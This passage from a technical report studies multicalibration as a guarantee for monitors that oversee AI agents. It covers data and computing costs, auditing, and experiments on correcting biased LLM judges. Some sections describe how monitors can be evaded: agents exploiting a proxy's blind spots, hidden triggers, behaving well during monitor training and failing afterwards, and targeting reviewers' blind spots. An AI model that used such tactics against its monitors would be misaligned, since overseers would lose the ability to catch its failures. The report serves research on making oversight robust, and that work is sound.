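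Bharti and colleagues assume that the outcome labels are correct, so their method cannot reveal failures that reviewers missed. They also assume that someone has measured the proxy's error, e, on data that include true group membership. The measured e must still hold in deployment, and an agent that learns where the proxy is wrong can raise e by taking more of the actions that the proxy misclassifies.

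## What do these guarantees cost in data, computing and time?

At a tolerance of one percentage point, multicalibration needs roughly 100 times as many labelled cases as ordinary calibration, even if every label is correct. It can also require a search that no known algorithm can do quickly in the worst case. Some guarantees need less data or computing, but each provides less protection. The known formulas for these requirements leave out constant factors and most logarithms, so they are better for comparing guarantees than for estimating how much data or computing a project will need.

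### Labelled data

Ordinary calibration needs little data because a monitor can satisfy it by predicting the overall failure rate for every case. Estimating that rate to within α takes about 1/α² cases, or 10,000 for α = 0.01. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that about 1/α³ cases, or a million for the same α, are enough for multicalibration, and that no method can use substantially fewer.

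The proof uses about 1/α kinds of case, whose true risks rise in small steps. A modest number of groups is enough to stop a multicalibrated monitor from lumping different kinds together, so it must estimate most of the individual risks accurately. With α = 0.01 there are about 100 kinds, and measuring the risk of each to within a percentage point takes about 10,000 cases.

The number of groups matters much less. If the test class contains N groups, the method of Noarov and Roth needs about

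(1/α + ln N) / α²

cases. The two terms in the numerator come from counting tests. A monitor with about 1/α prediction levels can be too high or too low at each one, which gives 2^(1/α) patterns of error. Each pairing of a group with a pattern is one test, and the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. With a million groups and α = 0.01, the formula gives 1.14 million cases. Doubling the number of groups adds only about 7,000, but halving the tolerance multiplies the total by more than seven.

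Precision is therefore the main demand on resources, especially for rare groups. Because the tolerance α is weighted by each group's share of cases, limiting the error to one percentage point within a group that makes up 1% of cases requires α = 0.0001, which makes 1/α³ a trillion.

An overseer with very few groups can avoid the general method's 1/α³ data requirement by measuring the failure rate separately for each combination of groups. With N groups, this takes about 2^N/α² cases, or 80,000 for three groups when α = 0.01. With seven groups, it takes more cases than the general method.

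Predicting more than one property of the outcome takes more data. An overseer might want the average severity of failures as well as their variance, or the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Variance cannot always be calibrated alone. Suppose half of all failures cause a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 2. The variance is zero within each kind but 1/4 over both, so no forecast of variance alone is right for each kind and for the whole. Forecasting the mean as well solves this, because the two kinds have different means. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that k such linked properties take about 1/α^(k+2) cases. For α = 0.01, that is 100 million cases for two properties and 10 billion for three.

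### The auditor's search

These figures assume that the learner can go through the groups one by one. A computer can do this for a million groups, but not for every group that a moderately large decision tree can define. When there are that many groups, the auditor needs a learning algorithm that can search them without listing each one.

This search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance, even if no rule in the class is perfect. Suppose half of a set of actions fail and the monitor gives each a 50% risk. If a group S contains more failures than predicted, with a weighted gap of g, then a rule that predicts failure in S and success elsewhere is right with probability 1/2 + 2g. For a gap of 0.01 this is 52%, so finding S gives the auditor a rule that beats guessing. Conversely, a weak agnostic learner can serve as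 the auditor, as described earlier. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a weak agnostic learner is necessary and sufficient for multicalibration, as Gopalan, Kim and colleagues recount in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022).

The search can be very hard when the rule for failures has exceptions. Suppose each action has 50 random yes-or-no features, and an action fails if an odd number of the features in a secret subset are present. There are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets. A guess that is wrong by a single feature predicts no better than a coin flip, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. Linear algebra finds the subset from little more than 50 examples if the rule has no exceptions, but that method fails if a random 10% of the outcomes break the rule. The known alternatives then take time that grows almost exponentially with the number of features.

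Real failures often have simpler patterns, such as being more common at night, which ordinary learning algorithms can find, so practical auditors use these algorithms as heuristics. The overseer can easily confirm a bad group found this way on fresh cases, but a bad group may still exist when the search finds none.

Multicalibration can take a lot of data and computing even with a perfect search tool. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) assumes such a tool, an oracle that returns the rule in the class that best fits any weighted set of examples. If d is the VC dimension of the class, its algorithm uses about d/α³ cases and d/α⁶ calls to the oracle. With d = 100 and α = 0.01, that is 100 million cases and 10¹⁴ calls. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least 1/α⁷ cases, which is 10¹⁴ at the same α.

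A learner that could list a representative set of rules would need only about 1/α³ + d/α², or 2 million cases, but the list could have around 10²⁰⁰ entries. Okoroafor proves that once d is at least about 1/α, a learner that makes a reasonable number of oracle calls can't avoid needing the extra data. The overseer therefore needs either far more labels or an impossible amount of computing.

The worst-case search is no easier for multiaccuracy. Researchers already knew how to build a multiaccurate predictor with about 1/α² calls to an agnostic learner. In *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove the converse, that about 1/α⁵ calls to a procedure for building multiaccurate predictors are enough for agnostic learning. With α = 0.1, the two bounds are about 100 and 100,000 calls. Known limits on agnostic learning by algorithms that use only averages over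 the data therefore also apply to multiaccuracy.

The converse is surprising because a single multiaccurate predictor can be useless. Suppose each case is a list of coin flips, the outcome is the last flip, and the tests depend only on the number of heads. A predictor that copies the first flip passes every test but is right only half the time. Casacuberta and colleagues request a series of predictors, each multiaccurate at every level of a weighted average of the earlier ones. Averaging cancels the noise and adds the calibration that each predictor lacks. The same approach gives multicalibration with about 1/α³ requests, compared with 1/α⁸ for a method that uses agnostic learning. With α = 0.1, that is about 1,000 requests instead of 100 million.

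Some guarantees described earlier need still more computing, notably outcome indistinguishability against tests that can query the predictor, and prover-estimator debate.

### Cheaper guarantees

Multiaccuracy needs only about (ln N)/α² cases, or about 140,000 for a million groups. It is enough to guarantee the earlier bound of εh + δ on failures in a recognisable group, but it does not make predictions reliable at each prediction level within a group.

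Calibrated multiaccuracy adds ordinary calibration over all cases together to multiaccuracy, which can be enough for omniprediction. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove that a monitor that randomises its predictions needs about (ln N)/α² + 1/α^(5/2) cases to achieve it, or 240,000 in the same example. A monitor that always gives the same case the same prediction needs about 650,000, and the known method for building it can take exponential time. Full multicalibration has no such gap in the data needed for randomised and fixed predictions.

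The earlier code-change example, in which 600 of the 2,000 access changes are bad, shows what this relaxation gives up. Suppose the monitor assigns risks as follows:

| Predicted risk | Access changes | Other changes | Bad changes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000, of which 300 are bad | 400, all bad | 700 of 1,400 |
| 10% | 1,000, of which 300 are bad | 2,000, none bad | 300 of 3,000 |
| 0% | none | 95,600, none bad | 0 of 95,600 |

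The monitor is perfectly calibrated overall, and its average prediction for access changes is correct at 30%. But an overseer who passes everything rated below 20% lets through 1,000 access changes with a 30% failure rate, three times the predicted rate.

Low-degree multicalibration, which Gopalan, Kim and colleagues introduced, catches this error. Degree 1 is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 also requires, for every group S,

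|E[ 1[x in S] · p(x) · (y − p(x)) ]| ≤ α

and higher degrees use higher powers of p(x). At degree 2, predictions within a group can't vary more than the true risks do, apart from a small error, so the monitor cannot be overconfident there. In the example, the two sets of access changes have the same failure rate but receive predictions of 10% and 50%. The left side is 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, so a tolerance below that would expose the error.

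Degree 2 can still miss errors at particular predicted failure rates. Suppose a group has equal numbers of actions rated 10%, 20% and 30%, and their true failure rates are 15%, 10% and 35%. The errors cancel both in the plain average and when weighted by the prediction, so the monitor passes the degree 2 test. But an overseer who lets through only the actions rated 10% would see 15% of them fail.

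Noarov and Roth's result for any finite list of tests implies that degree-2 multicalibration needs little more data than multiaccuracy. It doubles the number of tests, which raises the requirement from about 138,000 cases to 145,000. Using low-degree instead of full multicalibration saves more data when there are many kinds of failure. The data needed for full multicalibration grows exponentially with the number of kinds, while Gopalan, Kim and colleagues' bound for low-degree multicalibration grows in proportion to it.

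An overseer with one fixed threshold τ can use the same result by adding the test "in the group and rated at most τ" for each group. This limits the error among passed actions, which is all that the earlier threshold rule needs. It takes about 145,000 cases, compared with 1.14 million for full multicalibration. The guarantee covers only that threshold, so a team that later chooses a different one needs new tests.

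### Learning over many rounds

Against an adversary, the time required is the number of rounds before the average error becomes small. Error is measured using the cumulative calibration error defined earlier, computed within each group. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that no forecaster can guarantee that the worst group's cumulative error grows more slowly than T^(2/3) over T rounds. The best algorithms match this bound up to logarithmic factors.

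The proof doesn't require an adversary that reacts to the forecasts. The cases cycle through about T^(1/3) numbers between 1/4 and 3/4, and each round's number is the true probability of failure in that round.

An honest forecaster repeats the number it sees, and over 10,000 rounds its chance errors add up to about 460, as in the earlier argument for the T^(2/3) rate. Under ordinary calibration, a dishonest forecaster can reduce this total. If the actions it rated 40% have failed more than 40% of the time, it can also give 40% to some actions with a slightly lower risk, which cancels part of the error.

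Three groups prevent this trick by separating the rounds where the forecast is well above, well below, or close to the true probability. Within each of the first two groups, the errors have the same sign on average, so frequent dishonesty adds up to an error of order T^(2/3). If the forecaster is mostly honest, chance errors in the third group add up to the same order.

These groups depend on the forecast as well as the case. If groups depend only on the case, the same rate holds, apart from logarithmic factors, with about (log T)³ groups. But for a fixed number of such groups, multicalibration has the same rate as ordinary calibration, because the forecaster can run a separate copy of an ordinary calibration algorithm for each combination of groups.

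Ordinary calibration can achieve lower error than multicalibration, but the proven difference is tiny at practical scales. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* proves that ordinary calibration can achieve an error exponent below 0.66295, compared with 2/3. With 10,000 rounds and a constant of 1, this reduces the error from 464 to about 449. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient forecaster whose exponent is also below 2/3, by an unspecified amount. The best possible exponent is at least 0.54389, which would give an error of about 150, so there may be room for a much larger improvement.

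Multicalibration against an adversary takes about 1/α³ rounds to reach a tolerance of α, the same rate as for a fixed distribution, because an error of T^(2/3) over T rounds averages 1/T^(1/3) per round. With α = 0.01 that is a million rounds, or almost three years for an overseer who labels 1,000 actions a day. This estimate omits logarithmic factors, and the best known bound for a million groups requires about 51 million rounds. Subsequence regret needs fewer rounds. With a million experts, average regret falls to about 0.01 once a rule has selected roughly 140,000 rounds, if constants are ignored.

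An adversary makes large classes harder to search. Okoroafor cites a result that an online algorithm with only an oracle that fits past data cannot achieve vanishing regret in much less time than the square root of the number of rules, which is about 30 million steps for 10¹⁵ rules. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) avoids listing the class by assuming a stronger tool, an agnostic learner that already works online. It runs two copies of this learner for each prediction level. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) also starts from an online learner and extends the approach to omniprediction for several kinds of outcomes.

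### What an audit can certify

An overseer may need to check a monitor that someone else built. One natural measure is the monitor's distance to multicalibration, the smallest average change in predictions that would make it perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, prove that no finite sample is always enough to estimate this distance.

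Their example has three equally common kinds of case, with failure rates of 80%, 20% and 80%. One group contains the first two kinds and the other contains the last two. A monitor that gives every case 50% is perfectly multicalibrated, so its distance from multicalibration is zero. If the third rate rises even slightly, the second group's average is no longer exactly 50%, and the only predictor perfectly calibrated on both groups is the one that gives the true rates. The monitor's distance then jumps to about 0.3. An auditor would have to know the third rate exactly to tell these situations apart.

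Derhake and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first measures how far the monitor is from calibration within each group, multiplies that distance by the group's mass and takes the largest result. This measure changes smoothly with the true rates, and weighting by mass stops a group too rare to appear in the sample from dominating it. But a low score doesn't mean that a small repair would make the monitor perfectly calibrated within every group. The second alternative also requires calibration on every intersection of groups. This is practical with a few groups, but the number of intersections can grow exponentially with the number of groups, and the sample would miss most of them.

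The threshold rule needs neither distance, because it depends on each group's error summed over prediction levels. Okoroafor shows that estimating this sum can be harder than learning a multicalibrated monitor. The auditor must find one group and the right pattern of errors across all m prediction levels, out of 2^m possible patterns. For some classes where fitting the best rule is easy, approximating the sum closely is still NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists under standard assumptions.

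The swap error is a practical alternative that lets the auditor choose a different group at each level. It is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low swap error certifies the monitor. With d = 100, α = 0.01 and 100 levels, estimating the swap error takes about 100 million cases but only 200 calls to the fitting oracle, whereas estimating the ordinary error takes about 2 million cases but 2¹⁰⁰ calls. With only ten levels, estimating the ordinary error becomes practical, taking 1.1 million cases and 1,024 calls.

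The next table compares the resources needed for learning with α = 0.01 and, unless noted otherwise, a million listed groups or tests. The comparison omits constants.

| Guarantee | Data | Computing | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 10,000 cases | One average | Predictions at each level, over all cases together |
| Multiaccuracy | 140,000 cases | About 10,000 searches for a bad group | The average prediction in each group |
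| Degree-2 multicalibration | 145,000 cases | Similar searches, with twice as many tests | The group average, and against overconfidence within the group |
| Group tests at one threshold | 145,000 cases | Similar searches, with twice as many tests | The failure rate among passed actions in each group |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | 240,000 cases, or 650,000 for fixed predictions | Efficient if randomised, possibly exponential if fixed | Group averages, and each level over all cases together |
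| Multicalibration | 1.1 million cases | Grows with the number of groups | Every prediction level in each group |
| Multicalibration with a fitting oracle (d = 100) | 100 million cases | Up to 10¹⁴ oracle calls | The same, for groups too numerous to list |
| Multicalibration of two properties | 100 million cases | Efficient under extra conditions | Two linked forecasts, such as average severity and its spread |
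| Online multicalibration | 1 million to 51 million rounds | Updates for the groups in every round | Every level in each group, against an adversary |
| Subsequence regret | 140,000 selected rounds | One weight per expert | Losses on the selected rounds, relative to the best expert |

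## What have experiments with these methods found?

In experiments, multicalibration usually makes predictions more reliable on broad groups when there are thousands of labelled cases. The gains shrink, and sometimes vanish, on small datasets or when the original model was already well calibrated. The experiment closest to AI oversight corrects language models that judge other models' work.

### Correcting biased AI judges

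Developers often use a language model as a judge that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position, the longer answer, or an answer from their own model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (Stradiotti et al., 2026) treats each bias as a calibration error on a group of comparisons. For example, if a judge overrates long answers, its probabilities will be wrong among comparisons where one answer is longer.

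Every comparison has an answer in first place, so the researchers define the position groups using the alphabetical order of the names of the models that wrote the answers. One group contains the comparisons that showed the alphabetically earlier model's answer first, and another contains those that showed it second. The remaining groups are based on which answer is longer and which answers, if any, come from the judge's own model family.

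Their correction method, CaLLM, works as follows:

1. Ask the judge once for the probability that a person would prefer the first answer.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Subtract one embedding from the other and keep between 4 and 32 main components of the difference.
3. Give these components and the judge's probability to a multicalibration program from Meta, which Tax, Haimovich and colleagues describe in *MCGrad* (2025). It fits small decision trees to find where the probabilities are wrong, corrects them, and repeats the process on the corrected probabilities.

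CaLLM doesn't need to know which biases to look for, although one variant also receives the group labels.

The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The five datasets were MTBench (709 comparisons), RewardBench (3,000), PPE (10,200), ArenaExpl (53,800) and PKU (73,900, with safety-related prompts). The correct answer was the human preference, except in RewardBench, which uses manually verified judgements of correctness. The researchers trained CaLLM on four fifths of each dataset and tested it on the rest, keeping comparisons with the same prompt in the same part.

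The next table shows results on PKU. The score is a normalised percentage based on the largest cumulative error over any range of probabilities in the worst group, so lower is better.

| Method | Position error | Length error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without correction | 12.3 | 22.5 |
| Asking in both orders and averaging | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Temperature scaling, one correction for all cases | 5.6 | 19.8 |
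| Multicalibration on clusters of similar comparisons | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| CaLLM | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| CaLLM with the group labels | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Ordinary recalibration removed more than half of the position error but little of the length error. Multicalibrating on clusters removed only slightly more of the length error, probably because the clusters didn't separate comparisons by which answer was longer. CaLLM's inputs describe the difference between the answers, so it can more easily detect which one is longer. The choice of groups therefore mattered a lot, even among multicalibration methods.

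CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias, compared with methods designed to reduce judges' biases. The median reduction was 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The three exceptions were all on the two smallest datasets. On MTBench, the position error fell only from 15.9 to 13.4. With a different judge, Qwen 2.5-7B, CaLLM was best in 10 of 12 combinations.

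CaLLM also raised the main judge's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average. A correction can raise accuracy by moving a probability across 50%, which changes the judge's choice. If the corrected probability for the new choice is 65%, and that probability is accurate, the new choice is correct 65% of the time and the old one 35%. Changing 10% of all choices in this way would raise accuracy by three percentage points. Stradiotti and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with a deduction for any remaining multicalibration error.

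They also prove that CaLLM can miss a bias that its inputs don't reveal, much as a multicalibrated monitor can miss a group outside its test class. Adding the group label to the inputs solves this, if someone knows which label to add.

The correction sometimes works even when the inputs don't identify the group. On PKU, decision trees predicted the position group no better than chance, yet CaLLM reduced the position error by 77%. Much of that error was probably general overconfidence, which temperature scaling also reduced.

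Because the labels are mostly human preferences, a lower error doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is better at recognising the truth.

### Corrections that fail on new tasks

A correction learned on one kind of task may not work on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with 13 AI judges and eight kinds of task, including maths, code and summarisation. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction on one task and tested it on another, for a total of 1,176 transfers. They corrected only the overall score, without groups, so this tested ordinary recalibration.

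In the 448 main transfers, the results depended on how much the correction could change:

- **Platt scaling** stretches and shifts the scores. When fitted on the old task, it made predictions worse than no correction in 34% of transfers.
- **Temperature scaling** only moves scores towards or away from 50%. It made predictions worse in 13% of transfers.
- **Temperature scaling on the new task**, with just 16 labelled answers, made them worse in 9%.

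About a fifth of the Platt corrections assigned nearly the same probability to every answer. Such a correction can match the average on the old task but fail when the average changes.

Platt scaling fitted on another task could do more harm to stronger judges' predictions because their original probabilities were better. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it made predictions worse 55% of the time. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task never did.

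A judge's ratings can be right on an old task and wrong on a new one even if the rate of correct answers is the same on both. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a judge rates half of the answers at 25% and half at 75%, and both ratings are right on the old task. On the new task, 75% of the low-rated answers are correct and only 25% of the high-rated ones are. The overall rate is 50% on both tasks, but every rating on the new task is off by 50 percentage points. In the experiments, the difference in rates between tasks correlated only weakly with the effect of Platt scaling (0.25, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers). A formal test based on this difference detected only 13% of the bad corrections in simulations, even with 1,024 labels from each task.

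Reweighting old cases to resemble new ones didn't help either. A simple classifier could usually tell the two tasks' questions apart perfectly, so there were no similar old cases to give more weight. Universal adaptability, the protection described earlier against changes in the mix of cases, has the same limitation.

Better probabilities could lead to worse decisions. Under a fixed rule that accepted answers rated at least 50%, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728. An overseer who recalibrates a monitor should therefore also recheck its threshold.

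These figures are rough, since each task had only 40 questions and most of the judges were small. But the advantage of using a few labels from the new task also appeared when a second model wrote the answers.

### Earlier experiments

Work on language models began with risk scores for hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out that a model is more likely to be right about US state capitals than about citations for theorems in functional analysis. A score calibrated overall can hide this difference.

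Text has no ready-made columns, such as age or income, to define groups, so Detommaso and colleagues clustered prompts with similar embeddings and also had the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They found that the standard correction algorithm often overfits, because a cell may contain too few cases to estimate its true rate. They instead correct all of a group's cases with scores at or above a threshold, or at or below one, so each correction uses more data. They report better calibration and accuracy than existing methods across several language models and question-answering datasets. The cluster-based method in the PKU table is one of theirs, applied to a different problem.

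In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) asked whether a separate multicalibration step is worth adding. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 groups. They compared the results with ordinary training and standard recalibration, including isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the model's scores to the observed rates.

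The next table gives the worst group's calibration error in percentage points on MEPS, a dataset for predicting people's use of medical care.

| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | Haghtalab and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 8.9 | 10.4 | 7.6 |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 21.8 | 10.4 | 15.5 |
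| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15.5 |

Multicalibration helped the two poorly calibrated models, but made little difference or did harm when the model was already good. One explanation is that ordinary training already removes errors that a simple correction could fix, because fixing them lowers the training loss. The correction also requires labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on, which leaves fewer for training. On a mortgage dataset, reducing the worst group's error lowered the neural network's accuracy by about 2%.

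The benefits were larger for images and text. On images of lymph node tissue, multicalibration reduced one model's worst-group error from 7 percentage points to 2. But isotonic regression sometimes did better. On online comments, it reduced the error from 6 points to 3.2, while the two multicalibration algorithms reduced it to 4.3. Multicalibration also needed a long search for good settings, and many settings gave no improvement. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying standard recalibration first and checking its error on each group.

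### Boosting without repeated rounding

Many of these settings control how the algorithm rounds predictions into levels. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a method, inspired by MCGrad, that rounds only once, at the end. At each step, a learner receives the original features and the previous prediction, and outputs a better prediction. The process stops when no available update reduces the squared error by more than a set amount.

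The guarantee depends on what the learner can express. If it can add a multiple of any test to the prediction, the result is multiaccurate. If it can also limit this change to one range of predictions, the rounded result is multicalibrated. As with the correction algorithm, this is because the learner could use any remaining error to reduce the squared error further.

A more expressive learner needs fewer rounds. Suppose each test outputs 0 or 1, the learner always finds the best update, and the target error is 0.01. The proof gives a limit of 1.6 billion rounds if each update can change only one range of predictions, and 40,000 if an update can raise some ranges and lower others at once. But a more expressive learner needs more data to avoid overfitting, so the new method isn't necessarily more data-efficient than older boosting methods. The final rounding is still necessary, because a predictor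 that gives almost every case a slightly different value can have a large calibration error.

### Use at Meta

The largest published deployment of multicalibration is at Meta, where MCGrad corrects hundreds of models and makes over a million predictions a second. In live tests, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily, improved for 88.7% of them, though the median improvement was only 1.4%. The median calibration error fell by 54%.

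MCGrad was also tested on 11 public datasets, correcting a logistic regression model each time. Over a large set of automatically generated groups, it reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm. On the shorter lists of groups from Hansen and colleagues, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36%, respectively.

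Tax and colleagues conclude that multicalibration is more useful than the earlier study suggested. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different error measures and starting models. On MEPS, where the starting model already showed little error, MCGrad improved it by only 3%, which fits the earlier finding.

The correction didn't help every model. In a second comparison, of 65 models, calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined failures among the worst cases in the first comparison and traced most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing on different populations.

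### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies had an adversary who chose where to fail. RewardBench contains some deliberately tricky answers, but nobody wrote them to defeat CaLLM. Afrin and Shihab kept the judges and answers fixed, and nobody optimised against the judges. Overman and Bayati's experiments with Calibrated Collective Oversight included sabotage, but the researchers chose which patches to sabotage.

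The failures were also much more common, and the groups much larger, than in the earlier example, where 0.1% of actions fail and 0.05% are high-stakes. In each of the 11 public datasets that Tax and colleagues used, the outcome of interest occurred in at least 11% of cases. A group making up 0.05% of the data would contain only 37 of PKU's 73,900 comparisons, or about seven in each test set.

One of MCGrad's safeguards would make such rare failures hard to correct. By default, MCGrad requires the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in each leaf of a decision tree to be at least 20, where p is the current prediction. When p is small, this sum is close to the expected number of failures, so each leaf needs about 20 expected failures. The 500 high-stakes actions, each with a prediction of 0.1%, have a total of 0.5. MCGrad may still isolate these actions over several rounds if all 500 fail, because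 each correction raises their predictions, but no leaf can isolate them if only five fail. Without the safeguard, however, MCGrad might assign a risk of nearly zero to a small set of cases that happened to contain no failures.

The experiments also had known outcomes to learn from. Afrin and Shihab labeled code as correct or incorrect by running its tests, so the labels didn't depend on the judge's opinion. But an overseer may have no equivalent test for subtle sabotage. Futami and Ishida ran what they believe were the first experiments to correct multicalibration on real data with weak labels, but even these started from known outcomes.

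### An experiment on targeted failures

A direct test could use an AI agent that changes code in a simulated company. The experimenters would verify every planted failure, so they would know the true outcomes. Three teams would have separate roles:

- **Attackers** choose which actions fail, up to a fixed limit such as 0.1% of all actions. They know the monitor's code, its test class and its past scores, but not its future random draws.
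- **Defenders** choose the test class before they see any attack. They also train the monitor and set its threshold.
- **Referees** define the high-stakes group, keep the true outcomes, and decide which labels the defenders receive.

The main measure would be the number of high-stakes failures that get past the monitor when it can stop only a fixed share of actions. Without that limit, the defenders could win by stopping everything. The referees would compare the result with the result when the same number of failures are placed at random. They would also compare multicalibration with ordinary calibration, multiaccuracy and a simple rule that sends every recognised high-stakes action to a person. If the simple rule works just as well, multicalibration adds little for groups that the defenders can already name.

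The bounds are mathematical theorems, so the experiment would test whether their premises hold in practice. It could start with correct labels and a test class that contains the high-stakes group, then change one condition at a time:

1. The class contains only a broader group or an imperfect proxy for the high-stakes one.
2. The attackers use a trigger that no test in the class can compute.
3. The agent behaves well while the monitor is learning and starts to fail afterwards.
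4. The labels come from reviewers with a known blind spot, and the attackers aim for it.

Repeating each version with groups that make up 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of actions would show how quickly protection weakens as the group gets rarer. For a monitor that keeps learning, the referees should also record how many high-stakes failures get through before it responds.

The experiment would need many independent attacks as well as many actions. If one attack gets 500 failures past the monitor by the same trick, those failures are evidence of only one weakness. If 30 independently designed attacks all fail, the experimenters could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of similar attacks would succeed. That figure would apply only to attackers with similar skill and knowledge, so the experimenters would have to repeat the test as AI systems become more capable.
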